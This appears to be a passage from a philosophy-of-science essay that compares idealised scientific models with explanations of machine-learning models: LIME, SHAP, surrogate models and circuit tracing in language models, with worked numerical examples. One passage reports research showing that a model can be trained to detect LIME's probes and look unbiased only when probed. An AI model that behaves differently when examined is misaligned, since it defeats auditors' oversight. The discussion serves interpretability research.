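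The being could find the shared shape in a similar way. It would take the true outline of each neck at each moment, rescale the outlines to a common size, and see them become more alike as the break approached. Elgin could reply that no real neck ever has exactly the shape in the model. The theory gives that shape only in the limit where the neck has no width, and a real neck stops behaving like a continuous liquid before then, when it is a few molecules across. That is true, but the being could know how close each neck comes to the shape, and over what range of widths, without supposing that any of them reaches it.

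The same is true of the example from population biology. In a single population of 50 animals, chance hides the effect of selection. But suppose the being knows what happened in 10,000 such populations, all starting with the favoured variant at a frequency of one half. The average change in that frequency over one generation would be about 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0005. The being would learn from this average what selection contributes, without imagining an infinite population.

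Elgin is right that knowing every detail is not the same as understanding the pattern in them, and Potochnik agrees. Any being that wants to see what different drops have in common has to disregard their differences. But disregarding gravity is not the same as assuming that it is absent. Human physicists often have to assume it is absent because they couldn't solve the equations otherwise, or would lose track of the pattern if they did. A being without those limits could include gravity in the calculation and then disregard it.

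Elgin says only that God would "do well" to use idealised models, not that she would have to. Even if a model may be the quickest way to pick out the pattern, an omniscient being already knows the pattern and has no need to save time. So Potochnik seems to be right that we need false assumptions because of our limits, even if Elgin is right that the patterns would be worth understanding for any mind. On Potochnik's explanation, people should need fewer of these assumptions as their tools improve, and to some extent this has happened. A physicist with a fast computer can calculate how a particular drop breaks without treating its neck as a line, though she may still treat it as one to see why other drops break in the same way.

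## Simplified explanations of machine-learning models as idealisations

Potochnik thinks that people idealise because the world is too complicated for them to follow. Machine-learning models are often too complicated to follow as well, although people make them. Developers train these models on examples, such as past loan applications or labelled photographs, until the outputs are accurate enough, rather than writing out the rules themselves. To explain a rejection to a loan applicant, or to check an output themselves, they often use a second, much simpler model that misdescribes the first in places. As with the ideal gas law, the question is whether a partly false model can help anyone understand what it describes, which in this case is itself a model.

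The best-known models of this kind are neural networks, which consist of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed formula to the total and passes the result on. Developers can read every weight, but the largest networks have hundreds of billions of them, and a single weight means little by itself. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that in a linear system the effect of each input does not depend on the others, so we can consider them one at a time. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others.

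A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, even with full access to it. Some researchers try to find out what the parts of a network do. Others construct post hoc explanations, which use the model's behaviour to account for an output after it has been produced, without examining the model's parts.

### How LIME explains one output

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues published in 2016, is one of the most influential methods. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is local because it explains one output at a time, and model-agnostic because it needs only the inputs and outputs of the black box. It has four steps:

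1. Perturb the input: make many altered copies, for example by greying out patches of a photograph or changing the income on a loan application.
2. Query the black box: record its output for each copy.
3. Weight the copies: count those that resemble the original more heavily.
4. Fit a linear model: find the weighted sum of the features that best matches the recorded outputs.

In the last step, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes

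Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. Here f is the black box, z stands for each altered copy in turn, and π(z) is the weight from the third step. The coefficients of g are the explanation, which people usually see as a bar chart or as a photograph with the unimportant patches greyed out.

A case simple enough to work by hand shows what this involves. Suppose a lender's black box gives each applicant the score x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of years she has been in her job and x₂ is her spare income, meaning what she has left each year after bills, in units of £10,000. The lender approves scores of 4 or more. An applicant with three years in her job and £10,000 to spare scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender rejects her. LIME doesn't know the formula, but it can query the score at four nearby points, which are equally close to her and so count equally:

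| Years in job, x₁ | Spare income, x₂ | Black-box score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.61 | 2.60 |

The average score is 3.10 when x₁ is 3.1 and 2.90 when it is 2.9. A change of 0.2 in x₁ therefore changes the score by 0.2, which gives x₁ a weight of 1. The same comparison for x₂ gives averages of 3.30 and 2.70, and so a weight of 3. The fitted model is

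g = 3 + 1(x₁ − 3) + 3(x₂ − 1)

The linear model is off by only 0.01 at each of the four points. But for a second applicant, with one year in her job and £30,000 to spare, it gives 7, while the black box gives 3. The lender would reject her, although she passes easily under the linear model.

Because we know the formula here, we can also see what LIME has left out. The difference between the black box and the linear model is always (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 1). LIME treats the two features as if they acted independently, just as the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact.

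### The rationalisation objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions and relying on post hoc explanations of them. These explanations "must be wrong", she wrote in a passage that Páez quotes, because an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Boris Babic and three co-authors added in 2021 that such explanations are rationalisations. The reasons they offer need not be the ones that produced the output, so people get only "ersatz understanding".

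The philosopher Will Fleisher, who defends post hoc explanation, restated the objection in 2022 as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It is not perfectly faithful, meaning that its outputs do not always match those of the black box.
3. An explanation of which both these things are true probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

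If all three are true, post hoc explanations probably don't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two. The lender's score illustrates both, since the black box multiplies where the linear model adds, and the two give 3 and 7 for the second applicant. He rejects the third because what the first two say about post hoc explanations is also true of PV = nRT and other idealised models that help people understand the world.

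Rudin's own argument doesn't establish the third premise either. The statement "If your spare income rose by £10,000 and nothing else changed, your score would rise by 3" is exactly true of the lender's black box, but it contains far too little information to replace it. An explanation can also be wrong about the model as a whole and still correctly explain a particular decision.

Besides giving a counterexample, Fleisher draws on Potochnik and Elgin to argue that LIME's distortions help people in three of the ways idealisations help scientists. They simplify, since anyone can work out a linear equation with pen and paper. They flag features that make no difference, in the way Strevens describes, by giving them a weight of zero. They also isolate one causal pattern from the many in a network. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know what a small, realistic change would do, and LIME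 leaves out the effects of large ones.

His best example is a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME's picture greyed out the animal and left the snow behind it visible. The classifier had learnt to use snow as a sign of a wolf because the two went together in its training photographs. The linear model was false of the classifier, but the developers could use it to learn why the classifier gave its answers and to predict that it would fail on a husky in the snow. They met Potochnik's conditions for understanding those answers because they grasped a causal pattern that the classifier embodied and that their question was about.

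Fleisher's reply doesn't depend on the disputed claim that falsehoods can be part of understanding. Khalifa could say that the developers believed an approximately true explanation, "It answers 'wolf' when there is snow", and that the linear model helped them find it. Anyone who thinks PV = nRT can help people understand gases, whether as part of that understanding or as a means to it, has a reason to reject the third premise.

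The comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero has other evidence that they hardly matter in a thin gas. When LIME gives a feature a weight of zero, the zero comes from the fitting, and users have no independent reason to believe that the feature hardly matters. Suppose an applicant has three years in her job but nothing left after bills, so x₂ is 0. LIME gives her years in the job a weight of 0 and her spare income a weight of 3. Another year would not raise her score while she has nothing to spare, but it would be wrong to conclude that years don't matter to her, because they determine how much she would gain from any spare income. With six years in the job, each extra £10,000 would be worth 6 points instead of 3.

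Fleisher admits that simple models can also just be wrong. He treats the three benefits as evidence that a successful model is an idealisation, and says that people should judge a LIME model as they judge scientific models, for example by whether its predictions are correct. He also allows that good uses of these methods may be rare at present. He has therefore answered the claim that post hoc explanations cannot give understanding, but leaves open whether a particular explanation does.

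### Sullivan's test for a successful idealisation

Emily Sullivan, who argued with Khalifa that idealisations may be no more than conveniences, takes up that question. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the RIVM model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood can't be what was wrong with the Dutch one. SIDEs, which stands for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, is a set of questions for telling such cases apart:

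1. Purpose: what is the explanation for, and what do people need to know about the black box for that purpose?
2. Practice: how does the method simplify, and what justifies simplifying in that way?
3. Ideals and rules: what standard should the simplification meet, and what test would show that it does?
4. Presentation: do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

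An idealisation succeeds if there is a good answer to each question and the answers fit together. For the lender's score, the answer to the first question depends on who is asking. The rejected applicant wants to know how she could reach 4, and from the weights of 1 and 3 she can correctly work out that either another year in the job or about £3,300 more to spare would be enough. The same weights would mislead a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general, because they are reversed for the applicant with one year in the job and £30,000 to spare.

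On the second question, Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that LIME is meant to produce minimalist idealisations, the kind Strevens describes, which distort only factors that make no difference to the outcome. Here LIME distorts how the two features combine. How they combine makes a difference of 0.01 near the rejected applicant and of 4 points for the other applicant.

For the third question, Sullivan considers several possible rules. The strictest, which she calls "map", requires the simple model to match the black box on every input, and the linear model fails it. A weaker version requires only that the match be probable enough. If applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 4 on both features, the linear model agrees with the lender's decision in about 82% of cases. Nearly all the errors go in the same direction, which a single figure for faithfulness does not show. The linear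 model would approve about three in ten of the applicants whom the lender rejects.

Another rule, "elimination", requires the black box to give the same decision when we remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant. The rejected applicant's explanation passes trivially, because it doesn't treat either feature as irrelevant. The explanation for the applicant with nothing to spare also passes, since her score stays at 0 however long she has been in her job. Yet that explanation could easily mislead her about her years in the job. Elimination tests whether a feature matters while the others stay the same, so it can miss features that matter in combination.

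Sullivan concludes that leading methods fail. She cites experiments by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method reached nearly 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests for elimination directly, but other researchers have found signs that the methods would not reliably pass such a test. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues made invisibly small changes to images that considerably changed the explanation but not the output. Dylan Slack and colleagues built black boxes for which LIME and SHAP, another popular method, hid the most important feature. LIME's altered copies often look unlike real inputs, so a dishonest developer can train a model to detect them and give unbiased outputs for them while discriminating against real applicants.

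Sullivan's verdict seems too harsh where it relies on the "map" rule. The ideal gas law would also fail that rule, yet nobody thinks the law is deceptive because it is wrong about dense gases. A fairer rule would require agreement over a stated range. The instability and the hidden features are more serious problems because they can affect an explanation even in the case it was made for.

Sullivan also finds problems with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed a decision, such as "If you had £3,300 more to spare, we would have approved you". Their defenders say that these explanations can't be false, because they come from querying the black box. Sullivan answers that someone still has to choose which of many possible changes to report, and that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. If an applicant's race was the main reason for her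 rejection, advice on what she can change will leave that out.

Unlike an explanation of the black box, advice also has to be right about the world. The rejected applicant might find a better-paid job that leaves her with £15,000 to spare instead of £10,000. The increase is more than the extra £3,300, but she would have spent no time in the new job, so her score would be 0. The explanation was true of the black box but bad advice, because it did not account for how the features affect each other in her life.

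### When explanations disagree

SHAP explains an output by dividing credit for it among the features. In its simplest form, it starts from a typical case and switches the features one at a time to their values in the case being explained, recording how much each switch changes the output. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages them over every order. Suppose the lender's typical applicant has one year in her job and £10,000 to spare, and so scores 1. The rejected applicant scores 3. Switching the years from 1 to 3 adds 2 points, and her spare income is already typical, so SHAP assigns 2 points to her years and none to her spare income, whereas LIME gave spare income three times the weight of years.

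Neither explanation is wrong. LIME shows how small changes would affect her score, and SHAP shows what separates her from a typical applicant. Potochnik's example of the burst hairspray can is similar, in that one person needs the pattern about pressure and another needs the one about radiation. But people can choose between such patterns only if they know which question each one answers.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They rarely compared the numbers, because they knew that different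 methods measure different things. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these complaints into measures. One, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share. If each explanation lists five features and they have three in common, their feature agreement is 3/5. The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four real datasets and found that the explanations often disagreed, across several kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. These are small samples, but the participants use these methods professionally, so loan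 applicants are unlikely to do better.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing the disagreement by making agreement between explanation methods one of the aims in training the black box. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the explanations are right. In Elgin's story of the stolen textbook, the three pupils' matching descriptions were good evidence because the pupils were not on speaking terms. Developers who train a model until the methods agree have removed that kind of independence.

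Sullivan suggests using the methods together without merging them, as chemists do with incompatible models of the chemical bond. Each would cover what another misses, and an attack that defeated one might not defeat the rest. She admits that this would require a rule for weighing conflicting results, and that several explanations at once can overload recipients. Her suggestion therefore suits engineers auditing a model better than it suits applicants.

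Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that someone who uses a complete and linear attribution method, such as SHAP, to infer how a model behaves may do no better than by guessing at random. The result holds for fairly rich classes of model, including neural networks. A method is complete if the credit it assigns to the features adds up to the difference between the model's actual output and its typical output. It is linear if the credit for the sum of two models is the sum of the credits for each. The theorems cover common uses, such as finding out how the model responds to nearby inputs, detecting features it should not be using, and advising people how to change a decision.

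The lender's score shows how this can happen. Suppose we know only that SHAP has assigned the rejected applicant 2 points for her years and 0 for her spare income. Three different black boxes would give that result:

| Score | SHAP: years, spare income | Her score if spare income rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2, 0 | 3.30 |
| x₁ | 2, 0 | 3.00 |
| x₁/x₂ | 2, 0 | 2.73 |

More spare income would help her under the first score, make no difference under the second and harm her under the third. The SHAP values are the same for all three, so she could not use them to tell which score applies. A better way, shown in the last column, is to change her spare income and query the black box again. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that once people have defined exactly what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can do better than many complicated methods. The theorems don't show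 that SHAP always fails, and LIME is not among the methods named in them. LIME would distinguish the three scores here, because it queries the black box on inputs close to hers.

### Toy models of a whole black box

Since local explanations can be so unstable, Páez recommends at least combining them with a simple model of the whole black box. His *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses short lists of rules and small decision trees that lay people can follow. He compares them to toy models in science, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations, but argues that they are neither of the usual kinds of idealisation.

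One kind, Galilean idealisation, simplifies a problem to make it tractable until scientists can do the full calculation. Páez says that toy surrogates can't be Galilean, because anyone who removed all the simplifications would be left with the black box itself. This is true, but people can still remove some of the simplifications and learn from the result. Adding the term (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 1) to the linear model of the lender's score makes the model exact. A developer who allows a decision tree a few more branches can see how much its accuracy improves, as physicists can when they add a term to the virial equation.

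The other kind is minimalist idealisation, which has to identify the real difference-makers. Páez says this is impossible for surrogates, because many equally accurate ones exist that use different features, and there is no known truth by which to choose between them. But a developer can query the black box. Suppose one surrogate uses income, another uses postcode, and they are equally accurate because rich people tend to live in the same places. The developer can change the postcode on an application, leave the income alone and see whether the black box's output changes. Equally accurate surrogates show that accuracy is not enough to identify the difference-makers, but they don't show that there are none.

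Páez concludes that a toy surrogate is valuable because of what it enables particular users to do with the black box. One of his examples is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from a black box that predicts diabetes risk. Participants used either the tree or a list of rules to answer questions, such as which groups of patients were at high risk, and more of them answered correctly with the tree. This is good evidence that they understood the tree. Whether they understood the black box also depends on how faithful the tree was to it, and the tree was less accurate than the black box.

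Another of his examples supports Rudin instead. Jongbin Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to develop a checklist for deciding whom to release before trial. The checklist uses only two features, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, but it did as well as a black box that uses 64. As Páez describes it, they fitted the checklist to the court records, not to the outputs of another model, so it replaces a black box rather than explaining one. When a replacement is just as accurate, people can understand the decisions without having to ask how faithful an explanation is.

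### Understanding the explanation but not the model

Because a short list of reasons is easy to follow, people can easily mistake a grasp of the explanation for an understanding of the black box. They would then be like Pritchard's man, who could tell a fluent story about an arsonist. Krishna and colleagues mention several studies that suggest this happens. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand the explanation methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Lakkaraju and Bastani investigated whether misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy racially biased models, and Sullivan cites their work as showing that LIME can be used to manipulate trust. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could become worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly interpretable.

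The last result is a warning for Rudin too, because people won't necessarily use a transparent model critically. The result also fits the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers could test for that illusion by asking people to predict the black box's output for new cases after reading an explanation, but they often skip user tests. According to a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

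### What corresponds to the limits of the gas law

Physicists can use PV = nRT safely because they can calculate its error from the virial equation. We can also bound the linear model's error in the lender's case. If neither feature moves by more than d from the rejected applicant's values, the error is at most d². The largest error is therefore 0.01 for changes of up to 0.1, 0.25 for changes of up to 0.5, and 4 for changes of up to 2. If only one feature changes, there is no error. But we can calculate these limits only because we know the lender's formula, and nobody has a usable formula for a real black box.

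Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give an example of relying on something without knowing its limits. The British navy began giving all its sailors lemons against scurvy in 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. The navy had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy less effective. People could explain both the successes and the failures only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s.

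Boge and Mosig conclude that explanations people reach with the help of explainable AI should be testable, especially when they are about the world and not just the model. A good test is one on which rival explanations predict different results. To measure how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E, they adopt the formula

(P(H|E) − P(H|not E)) / (P(H|E) + P(H|not E))

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The value is 1 if H explains E perfectly, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. Let one hypothesis be that the lender's score multiplies the two features and its rival be that the score adds them with weights of 1 and 3. Near the rejected applicant they are almost impossible to tell apart. For one year and £30,000, the first predicts a score of 3 and the second predicts 7. Suppose they start out equally likely and each has a 95% chance of predicting correctly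 if it is true. If the black box then returns 3, the first hypothesis has an explanatory power of 0.9 and its rival has −0.9.

Tests like this are much quicker to run on a black box than on a disease, since a developer can run thousands of queries in the time it takes to set up one experiment. But they don't provide a full equivalent of the virial equation. LIME compares its linear model with the black box only on the copies it has sampled, and warns the user if it can't find a reasonable fit to those. If it divides a photograph into 50 patches, there are over a quadrillion ways to grey some of them out, and it typically tries a few thousand. The limits also differ between inputs, and developers have to measure them again whenever they retrain the model, whereas the limits of PV = nRT for carbon dioxide stay the same.

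Measuring the limits is practical, though, when a decision depends on only a few features. The lender could query the score at several hundred points within half a year and £5,000 of the rejected applicant's figures, and find that the linear model was never off by more than 0.25. If the lender gave her that range along with the weights, she would know that the explanation covers a small increase in her spare income but not a change of job.

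## Explanations of what happens inside a neural network

LIME could show how the lender's score changed around one applicant, but not how the black box arrived at the score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a network arrives at its outputs by studying its internal parts. They simplify heavily too, because nobody could follow a description that included every part. But unlike biologists and physicists, who can seldom measure everything in a real system, they can read every number in the network and change any of them to see what happens.

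Single neurons, the simple units that make up the layers, are often hard to interpret. In a language model, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. A circuit is a set of features or other parts, together with the connections through which they produce an output.

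To find features, researchers often train a sparse dictionary, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activity by adding together a few entries at a time from a long list. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 are active for each token (a word or part of a word). A researcher can read the passages in which a feature is active and give the feature a label such as "Texas".

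### Replacing part of the network

A language model of this kind has two main types of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published circuit tracing, a method that replaces the MLP layers with a sparse dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The replacement for the MLP output at layer l is

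ŷₗ = W₁ₗa₁ + W₂ₗa₂ + … + Wₗₗaₗ

where aₖ lists how active each feature at layer k is, and Wₖₗ contains the weights with which those features contribute to layer l. Training brings ŷₗ close to the MLP's real output while penalising the dictionary for using many features at once.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the resulting replacement model on a small research model with 18 layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly, as well as the easiest ones, which it predicted with at least 80% confidence. The match rate is far better than chance, since a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, but it is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original. Small errors in one layer alter the next layer's input, so they build up.

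To explain the output for a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, at their values in the original model, and do the same with the factors that rescale the network's activity. At each layer, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. The local model then matches the original exactly, but only because of these error terms.

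Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the features contribute 8, so the error term is 2. If a researcher then suppresses an earlier feature, the number in the original model might fall to 4 and the features' contribution to 5. The error term stays at 2, so the local model gives 7 instead of 4. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input. The linear model of the lender's score had the same limitation.

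Letting a feature act on many layers at once also changes the order of events. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. This chain disappears in the cross-layer version. The result is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model contains such a chain.

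The researchers finally draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to others and to the output. Even after they remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so they group related features by hand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe this as a rough estimate and say that their published examples are successes. The quarter and the 50% measure different things, since a replacement could reproduce an output without anyone understanding how.

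### Results from 2026

Later replacements have done better on some measures, but progress is hard to judge because the models and prompts differ. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a small model, Qwen-3 0.6B, agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts came from the paper's own study of how AI agents use memory, and it used a different kind of dictionary, so the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives the figure of about 50% for cross-layer transcoders.

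*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores from Ameisen and colleagues. The replacement score is roughly the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit for paths that include an error term. On 100 prompts, the paper's best dictionary scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a version that fixed the number of active features in each layer. The gain is modest, and more than a third of the influence still passes through errors that nobody can interpret.

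Researchers have also extended the approach to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it targeted in FLUX.1 with dictionaries, without error terms, and the altered model still produced "qualitatively the same images" as the original. This is good evidence that the dictionaries preserve much of what matters to the picture. But people may overlook small differences in an image more easily than in text, where a different token can change the meaning of a sentence.

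Replacing the neurons may not even be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from one common type of dictionary, and used the neurons to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a dictionary reproduces each layer from how well the whole altered model reproduces the original's behaviour. On the second measure, transcoders did substantially worse than simplified versions of the network's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite ranking, using a cruder method of simplifying the neurons. If the newer results hold up, the invented features may be a convenience of the kind that Sullivan and Khalifa describe, at least for some purposes.

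### Does the network embody the pattern?

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompt Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completes the prompt with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

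This gives people a causal pattern to grasp, as Potochnik's first condition requires. If the state were different, the capital would be too. They also need to know roughly where the pattern holds, which is harder. The graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although they had found many features that promote particular words.

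To test whether the original network embodies the pattern, the researchers intervened on it. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The network's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a matching output, because it is hard to see why the answer would change to California's capital if the network did not use the state as an intermediate step.

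For Woodward, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the factor in question. These experiments come close to this but do not always achieve it. To change the output, researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, or well above their usual strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism. But a network might also respond to such extreme values in ways that play no part in its normal operation.

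Some of the confirmations are also automatic. The researchers hold certain layers at precomputed values during an experiment, so a feature's direct effects on others in those layers have to agree with the graph. Only the indirect effects can differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the network's output as the most important evidence, which seems right, since the change to "Sacramento", for example, was not guaranteed.

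The results for the addition 36 + 59 are more mixed. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the network had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The results fit the separation into two paths, but not the simple account of how one of them works.

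Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more broadly by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence the graphs assigned to a feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. But when the researchers disturbed both the local replacement and the original, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged more with each further layer. The size of the effects diverged more than their direction. So the evidence supports broad claims, such as the claim that a Texas step comes before "Austin", better than exact predictions about features many layers apart.

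Potochnik's third condition fails more often than the Dallas example suggests, because the method doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "(b) 1945" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the output to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph omitted how the model identified this option as correct, and the researchers found features for correct answers only when they investigated further. Someone who wants to know how the model chose 1945 learns almost nothing from the graph, even if every connection in it is real. Anthropic's researchers introduced a way to break down attention as well in a later update on Transformer Circuits Thread, so it may be possible to close this gap.

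### From the replacement to the original

On Elgin's account, a researcher should impute to Claude 3.5 Haiku only the properties that the Dallas graph exemplifies. The graph exemplifies an order of steps, from city to state to capital. It does not exemplify the number of features in each group or the way a single feature contributes to many layers, just as a paint card does not exemplify its own size.

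The evidence from interventions is mostly what entitles her to impute the graph's order of steps to the original model, because that order might exist only in the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues strengthened this evidence by labelling and grouping the features before they measured the effects of intervening. Otherwise, they could have chosen groups that made the graph look right. Where most of a graph consists of error terms, there is little to impute. In one example, somebody scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. The part of the graph for the scrambled text consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

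The replacement model also needs something like Frigg and Nguyen's key, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has no part called "Texas". The transcoder's weights provide one by converting each feature into a pattern of activity in the original model. These weights were learned from a large body of text and stay the same for every prompt, so nobody can adjust them to suit the Dallas example.

A more flexible key can make almost any explanation fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a method that starts with a proposed algorithm and searches the network for activity corresponding to its steps. In one task, the network had to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate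 step, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

To test such an algorithm, researchers first train a map that rearranges the network's activity so that one portion of it is supposed to represent this step. They then copy that portion from a run on one sentence into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which add up activities with fixed weights. Sutter and colleagues also allowed the map to be a small neural network. With those maps, the algorithm passed 100% of the tests even on untrained language models with random weights.

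They also proved that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input. A map this powerful can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. The rule "take a fifth off the ideal pressure" had a similar defect, since it gave the right answer for one container of carbon dioxide but no information about molecules.

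This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a perfect score alone that a network embodies a pattern. But Sutter and colleagues exposed some of the bad maps by testing them on sentences with names that had not occurred in the maps' training, which made the scores fall sharply. With linear maps, the scores also rose roughly in step with the network's ability during training, which is what we would expect if the network were gradually learning the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason, and some linear maps scored better than the network did on the task. Still, restricting the map in advance and testing it on new cases gives researchers more reason to trust it than its score alone does.

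In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained language models on controlled tasks, such as processing balanced brackets, and then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on tests of systematic generalisation than on familiar kinds of data. Sometimes only the original generalised. In other cases the simplified version generalised better, so a researcher who relied on it would credit the network with a rule that the network did not reliably follow.

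### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. A simple example is the function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A small network can compute XOR from inputs A and B with two neurons. The first neuron, h₁, adds the inputs. The second, h₂, is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network calculates h₁ − 2h₂ and outputs 1 if the result is above a half.

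| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We could say that h₁ represents "at least one input is 1", that h₂ represents "both inputs are 1", and that the network answers 1 when the first is true and the second false. We could also say that h₁ already encodes the answer, since it equals 1 in exactly the rows where the answer is 1, and that the rest of the network just passes this on. Both interpretations fit the whole table, but they predict different results when we change h₁. If we run the network on 0 and 1 but set h₁ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1, the result is 2 − 0 = 2, so the network answers 1. The first interpretation predicts this answer, while the second predicts 0.

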